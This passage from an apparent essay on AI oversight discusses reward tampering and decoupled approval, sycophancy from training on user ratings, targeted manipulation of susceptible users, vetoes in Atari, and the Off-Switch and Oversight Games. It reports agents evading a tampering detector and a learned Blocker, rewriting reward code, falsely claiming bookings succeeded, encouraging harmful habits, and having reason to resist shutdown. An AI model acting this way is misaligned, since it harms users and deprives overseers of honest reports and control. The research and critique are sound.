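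Decoupling can fail in the same way when the agent influences the nurse's opinions. If a flattering letter puts her in a good mood and she adds 0.2 to every score that day, the 0.2 cancels. If the letter convinces her that short replies are better, the change depends on which reply she is scoring, so it doesn't cancel. Decoupling therefore protects much better against a general rise in scores than against persuasion on a specific point.

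The nurse must also be able to judge long-term value, and decoupling makes this harder. Christiano would let her wait to see how the patient responds before she scores a reply, but with decoupling she often scores a reply that nobody sent, so there is no response to wait for. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest having AI assist the overseer.

### Apples and blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar and colleagues designed to study tampering. An agent collects apples there, and its reward is stored only as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push or throw. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that the agent can unlock, and collecting it ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

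The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The results were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
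| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward that the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental moves. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. But most of the improvement came from replacing long-term reward with approval, which stopped agents from going out of their way to reach the blocks. Agents trained on approval alone still grabbed any blocks they passed while collecting apples, and decoupling reduced this.

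The detector caught all the tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but the agent that trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. With decoupled approval, the overseer did not try to detect tampering, so the agent had no detector to evade.

In these 2020 experiments, the overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. It never tired, and it could judge long-term value. Agents trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could score. Each result averages only two training runs. The table is good evidence that the mathematics still holds when applied to neural networks, but little evidence about human judges.

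Later work has moved to language models. Farquhar and colleagues cite decoupled approval, but their method, MONA, scores the action that the agent took. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tests a simpler separation, between the grade a model gives its own work and the reward it receives. The paper reports results for two small models. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon gave its summaries nearly full marks, while their measured quality stayed at about 0.05, against 0.20 with an outside grader. When the models still graded themselves but the grade no longer affected the reward, they overrated their summaries by about 0.55 instead of 0.92, and hardly overrated their arithmetic at all. They remained overconfident about their summaries even with no incentive to inflate the grade.

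A model can easily falsify a grade it gives itself. Denison and co-authors tested whether models would go further and rewrite the code that computed their reward. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and some models then rewrote the reward code without having been trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews the experiment, notes that this happened in fewer than 1% of cases and after an artificial sequence of tasks. But neither retraining the models to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the rewriting.

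### Training on thumbs-up

A chatbot can influence its ratings without access to any code if the person it talks to also rates it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

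According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users who tried the new model before release liked it, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

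The episode shows that approval of a product can rise among the people it affects even as the product gets worse. A user is not a detached judge of a reply that has just fuelled their anger. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

Meta's engineers wanted to increase engagement with their social chatbots but were cautious about such ratings. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found data on users' reactions noisy and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators. In the end, they used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only for selecting examples for the model to imitate. They say it is still an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

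Annotators may like agreement too, though recent evidence suggests only a weak preference. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Often the user was right, so agreeing was appropriate. When users made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to a public website that compares chatbots still favoured the more agreeable reply, by 23.4 points, but people in a collection designed to represent diverse values favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. The preference for agreement depends heavily on who the judges are and what developers ask them to do.

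A weak preference can have a large effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the standard training objective, under which the best policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales, where r is the learned reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistake to one that corrects it. The usual formula turns this into a reward gap of 0.2. If the model originally gave each reply half the time, after training it agrees 55% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 10 and 98% at β = 20. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more frequent.

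Sycophancy may not originate in training on ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one team found it in models trained only to predict text, but a later check on OpenAI's models of that kind didn't reproduce the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, with no further training.

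### Two users in a hundred

Telling people what they want to hear is a mild form of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied whether training on users' ratings can produce worse forms. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

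In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who tried it would enjoy it at first and then rate the chatbot more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. It raised its ratings by changing the circumstances of the users who rated it. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the failure, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

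Not everybody rewards bad advice, so Williams and colleagues also made only some of the users in a therapy setting susceptible. Even when these were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 1 and honest advice 0.5, while others rate encouragement 0.2 and honest advice 0.9:

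| The model's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.216 |
| Advises everyone honestly | 0.892 |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 0.902 |

Targeting earns the highest average reward, but only by 0.01. Developers watching the average would see a tiny improvement and no sign of harm. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect it either, as models trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

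Countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, and in the booking setting it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning might not have exposed the manipulation either, since the chatbot nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

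No real person took part in these experiments, and the researchers admit that some of the simulated users were unrealistic. Real users might punish bad advice more often. A model that can identify its judge has an incentive to treat each judge differently, and this result depends less on the simulation than the others do. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are better protected, because the model usually has no information about them and can exploit only weaknesses that most of them share. A patient rating her own letter lacks this protection, but the clinic's nurse has it if she reads a random sample of letters addressed to other people and the agent never learns who she is.

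## What oversight does besides assigning scores

Hiding the nurse's identity from the agent protects her scores, but a clinic would expect her to do more than score letters. She would also have to hold back a dangerous reply, switch the agent off if it began writing many of them, and take responsibility for the result if a patient complained. Claim 7 is that scoring actions captures what matters in human oversight, and that a theory can therefore leave out the rest of her job.

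### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act lists what people must be able to do when they oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that sorts job applications, and scoring isn't on the list. Providers have to design the system so that its overseers can understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

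These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The clinic's agent could fall into the later group, since it tells patients whether to go to hospital. Organisations that use high-risk systems must also ensure that the people who oversee those systems are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

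Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that writers on AI often confuse oversight with control. In their terms, control acts before or during an operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either sets policy or reviews what has already happened, and it often leads to repairs, penalties or better rules. Oversight can prevent harm only by triggering some form of control. For example, an alarm that flags strange replies to patients protects them only if somebody then holds the replies back.

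By these definitions, Christiano's overseer exercises both oversight and control. She reviews a reply that the agent has already written, so she has no control over that reply. But training on her scores changes the agent's later replies, and Manheim and Homewood count such training as control.

Having a formal power doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it well. A nurse who can't tell what is wrong with a reply will use a veto no better than she uses a score. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only as a formality, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) warns against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A second reviewer may catch the first one's slip, but more reviewers don't help with a kind of fault that none of them understands.

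### Which powers a reward can replace

Changing an agent's instructions can be described fairly well in terms of rewards. Suppose the clinic closes its blood-test room on Monday. The manager can add a sentence to the agent's instructions, and every later reply can take it into account. With scores alone, the nurse would have to mark down each reply that offered a blood test, and the clinic would then have to retrain the agent. Developers can still describe the change with rewards by treating instructions as part of the state. They train the agent on many different instructions, the nurse scores how well each reply follows the current ones, and the agent learns to follow new ones too.

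Answering an agent's questions is harder to replace with scores. An agent can learn from scores when to ask, but scores don't supply the answer. Suppose that before writing a patient's letter, the agent asks whether the patient is really allergic to penicillin, and the nurse answers that an earlier doctor mistook a viral rash for an allergy. A score of 0.2 on the finished letter would arrive later and could have many causes.

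Rewarding the agent can't replace accountability, which is a duty that falls on people. If a reply harms the boy with the fever, his mother may want to know who was responsible, appeal against a decision or claim compensation. Giving the agent a score of 0 doesn't help her do any of these. Manheim and Homewood classify liability and appeals as forms of oversight that remedy harm, and add that legal oversight sometimes requires a person to be accountable as well as involved.

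### Vetoes and very low scores

For an agent that has finished learning and never makes a mistake, a veto is equivalent to a score so low that no other reward could make up for it. If the agent can get at most 100 from everything else and loses 1,000 for a fatal reply, its best policy is never to write that reply, and a nurse with a veto would have nothing to block.

In the mathematics, however, a score changes the reward function, while a veto changes the transition function, which determines how the world responds to an action. When the nurse vetoes an action *a* that the agent proposes, she substitutes a safe action *a\**, and the world responds to *a\**. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try a bad action, or one like it, before it can learn from a penalty, but a veto blocks the action on the first attempt.

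A filter also works on the version of the agent already in use. If a fault would spoil 3,000 replies while the clinic retrains its agent, a filter that caught 98% of them would let through only 60.

In the appendix to his essay, Christiano allows for oversight besides assigning scores. He writes that the first line of defence against an attack by the agent is to delay carrying out its action so that the overseer can inspect it. That inspection amounts to a veto, and it isn't part of the reward R(a).

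### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) was an early test of vetoes in three Atari games, each with one outcome chosen to count as a catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced any action that was about to cause a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty for proposing it. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. They set it to block actions even when the estimated risk was low, accepting needless blocks so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible.

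| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 death in 10,000 frames, against 1 in 200 without oversight |

Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Saunders and his co-authors also trained agents that received the penalty but whose actions were no longer blocked once the person had stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could get in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they didn't stop causing them altogether in any of the three games.

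In Pong, agents kept attempting catastrophes because they forgot the penalty. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen no longer experiences the penalty, and its network keeps changing as it learns other things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. Agents under the Blocker still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its most likely action. A correct and enormous penalty therefore did not replace a veto, at least with the learning algorithms of 2017.

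An agent can evidently find the errors in a learned veto like the Blocker, just as it can in a reward model. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level instead of struggling with the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent discovered that it could wait for the Coyote to kill it in the top right corner, where the Blocker didn't detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

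All these catastrophes could also be avoided at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. A veto helps less when the decisive mistake comes long before the harm. In Pong, for example, a player about to lose a point often made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time as

time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

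In Pong, a person had to watch for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts). The agent attempted catastrophes often at first, but once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take about 110 days of continuous watching. A person therefore has to wait longer for examples of what to block as the agent's behaviour improves. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year, and the researchers concluded that their version of the method wouldn't scale.

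Developers can now describe a catastrophe to a language model instead of waiting for 120 examples. This removes much of the labour, but the model may still miss catastrophes that nobody thought to describe.

### The off switch

An agent that maximises its return can have a reason to interfere with its stop button. Suppose the clinic's agent expects to collect another 50 in reward if it keeps running and nothing if the nurse switches it off. It then gains by keeping her away from the button. The clinic could give it a reward of 50 for every shutdown, but the right amount changes with the reward the agent expects from running. On a day when it expects only 40, it would gain by provoking her into pressing the button. MONA-style training removes this motive because a myopic agent has no later reward to protect, but the clinic still needs a stop button that works.

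Assistance games approach the problem by changing what feedback means. In an assistance game, a person and an AI agent share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The agent begins with a range of possible goals θ and treats everything the person does, including giving a score or reaching for the switch, as evidence about which one is right:

P(θ | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | θ) P(θ)

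The agent assigns a goal a higher probability if a person with that goal would have been likely to give this feedback. It tries to achieve the goal, and a high score is useful to it only as information. It would gain nothing by changing a 0.1 to a 0.9 in the clinic's database, because a score it has forged is not evidence of what the nurse wants. The people who trained virtual dogs also seem to have meant their feedback as information.

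The Off-Switch Game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors published in 2017, applies this idea to shutdown. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that sending a certain reply is worth 10 to the nurse and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. She knows which. The agent's options are:

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Sends the reply | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
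| Lets the nurse decide whether to switch it off | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The agent does best by leaving the switch in her hands. In general, if U is the unknown value of acting, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

so deferring to a person who always decides correctly is never worse than deciding alone. But real people make mistakes. If the nurse makes the wrong decision in a fraction e of cases, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, and the agent does better to send the reply without her once e exceeds 40%. Deferring also gains nothing if the agent is certain that the reply is good. This is the weak point of the approach. An agent with a wrong idea of how people express their goals can become certain of the wrong goal, and then it has no reason to let anyone stop it.

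An assistance game still has a reward function, as in reinforcement learning, but the overseer never computes it. Her scores are only one of several kinds of evidence about it.

### When to ask and when to trust

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the Off-Switch Game to a sequence of decisions. At each step, a fixed, already trained policy proposes an action. The agent chooses whether to go ahead ("play") or defer ("ask"), and a person simultaneously chooses whether to step in ("oversee") or not ("trust"). The person can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

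In Overman and Bayati's model, a person can't override an agent that plays, meaning one that acts without deferring to them. The rule represents systems where forced intervention is impossible or impractical. It makes the veto much weaker than the one in the Atari experiments, which worked whether or not the agent cooperated.

Their main theorem concerns games in which the values of the two players, V, have a common part Φ:

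V_AI = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_AI(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_AI, π_H) + U_H(π_AI)

Here π_AI and π_H are the policies of the agent and the person. Each player's U depends only on what the other player does. Suppose the agent stops asking in some situation and gains 3. The person's policy hasn't changed, so U_AI is unchanged and Φ must have risen by 3. The person therefore gains 3 plus any change in U_H. The theorem also assumes that asking is a burden, meaning that U_H doesn't fall when the agent asks less. Under that assumption, the person gains at least as much as the agent, so more autonomy can't benefit the agent at the person's expense.

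The result depends on these conditions. If U_H fell by 5, the person would lose 2 while the agent gained 3. This is roughly what happened to the simulated users whose chatbot earned high ratings by encouraging their harmful habits. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications that designers should meet when they set the costs and penalties, and don't claim that the conditions hold naturally.

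In a grid-world experiment, an agent started with a policy that cut through lava. Its overseer knew nothing about the goal and chose at random among the moves that avoided lava. The agent learned to ask the overseer near the lava, the overseer learned to step in there, and the agent reached its goal without touching any lava. In the main experiment, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the human on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. Safety violations fell, but no real person took part.

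The Oversight Game gives both players rewards, but the power to intervene comes from the rule that determines which action is taken. The rewards only affect when the players learn to use that power. A theory with the rewards but without that rule could not represent the person's intervention.

### Equal scores, different policies

Claim 7 faces a deeper objection, which applies even if the overseer's only job is to train the agent. Two agents could earn identical scores on every letter the nurse has read, one because it writes good replies and the other because it writes whatever it expects her to score highly. They would behave differently once they could tell that nobody would score a letter, or once they found a way into the database. The clinic couldn't tell which agent it had by scoring more ordinary letters.

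Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does. In his example, someone eats pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward in the brain. A process called credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. Turner describes reward in machine learning as "chiseling cognition" into the agent's network. In the policy-gradient methods used for decoupled approval, for instance, the score only sets the size and sign of a change to the network's parameters, and the changed network need not represent the score.

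Turner concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning probably won't come to value reward primarily for its own sake, and that designers shouldn't read a reward function as a statement of how good each outcome is. When the nurse gives a reply a score of 0.9, she strengthens whatever in the network produced it, which could be concern for the patient, a preference for long letters or a guess about what she likes.

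If an agent never tampers during training, no reward strengthens the habit. The fact that tampering would earn the most reward therefore does not show that the agent will tamper, though discussions of tampering often argue that it does. Similarly, an agent will not necessarily care about patients because its scores depended on how patients fared. Both arguments wrongly assume that what the reward favours determines what the agent learns.

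Training could still produce an agent that aims to please whoever scores it. Suppose the nurse who scores an agent's letters to patients likes long ones, but the patients prefer short ones. An agent that knew this and wrote long letters anyway would be putting the nurse's preference ahead of the patients'.

Such an agent would be consistent with Turner's account of how training works, because it could have acquired a habit of working out what graders want without valuing reward for its own sake. The distinction may not matter much for the clinic, though, because either kind of agent would put the nurse's score before the patient.

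Varied training may favour this habit of finding out what the grader wants, because it raises the score on every scored task, while many other tricks work on only one. If an agent practises one task 100,000 times, training has 100,000 chances to strengthen either the habit or a trick that works only on that task. If the agent practises 1,000 tasks 100 times each, training still has 100,000 chances to strengthen the habit, but only 100 to strengthen each single-task trick. Developers train general assistants on many kinds of task, so if this conjecture is right, the scores of these assistants will be the least informative about why they behave well.

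### Looking inside the model

An overseer who can't tell two agents apart by their behaviour could try to examine how they work internally. Evan Hubinger (evhub), the AI safety researcher who wrote *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), defended this kind of oversight in an exchange with Wei Dai under Christiano's essay. Dai worried about unplanned attacks. A line of thought about an unrelated topic might happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and earn a high score. Training would then strengthen that line of thought, and an overseer who looked for hostile intentions in the agent's reasoning would find none.

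Hubinger proposed inspecting the model repeatedly as it changes. Suppose an attack needs at least *r* training steps to develop. A person with help from an earlier version of the model can examine the versions produced since then, and if one contains the beginnings of an attack, developers can retrain from the version before it. If a problem persists once it has appeared, the inspector can find the first version with the problem by checking the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the first one, and repeating. Ten inspections are enough for 1,000 versions. If she can't tell whether a version is acceptable, developers can retrain it to be easier to understand.

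Developers could turn the inspector's verdict into another score. Hubinger considered this, along with making transparency a condition the model has to satisfy, or leaving it out of training and having people repair or reject bad models by hand. He preferred a score to a condition because he expected transparency to be so difficult to achieve that the model would need constant pressure towards it. But a model under that pressure may learn to look transparent, just as it may learn to look helpful. Hubinger thought a condition wouldn't prevent this either, because a model that developed its own goals might deceive the inspector even if training gave it no incentive to. He wanted a more general safeguard, such as myopia or corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and shutdown).

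Dai asked how the inspector could be sure of catching every attack without raising too many false alarms. He wrote that ruling out one class of attacks doesn't help much if others remain. Hubinger answered that this was the hard part and still an open question. They disagreed about whether training would always change models gradually enough for an earlier version to help inspect a later one. Hubinger said he would be surprised if it didn't, while Dai pointed out that people can sometimes improve things in sudden jumps, so a future training method might too.

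Leaving out inspection would therefore weaken claim 7 more than leaving out any other power, but inspection is also the power people least know how to use. Wen and colleagues tried to recognise a model's incorrect programs from its internal activity and did little better than chance, which shows how far a promising tool can fall short on a model that wasn't designed to be easy to interpret.

### A theory of training

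Christiano can reasonably reply to much of this that he set out to explain how people should choose rewards for training an agent, and that a theory of training doesn't have to describe everything people do to keep the agent safe. The clinic can train its agent on the nurse's scores and also give her a veto, a stop button and a procedure for complaints.

The reply is weaker when the other powers affect what the agent learns, as they often do. If the clinic trains only on letters the nurse allowed, it reinforces whatever gets a letter past her, including faults she doesn't notice. In Road Runner, the agent learned to die where its Blocker couldn't recognise the danger, a policy that makes sense only as a response to both the game's rewards and the veto. In Pong, the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, but the agent kept attempting them. Anyone who watched only the finished games would have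 seen no catastrophes and might have concluded that the agent no longer needed a Blocker.
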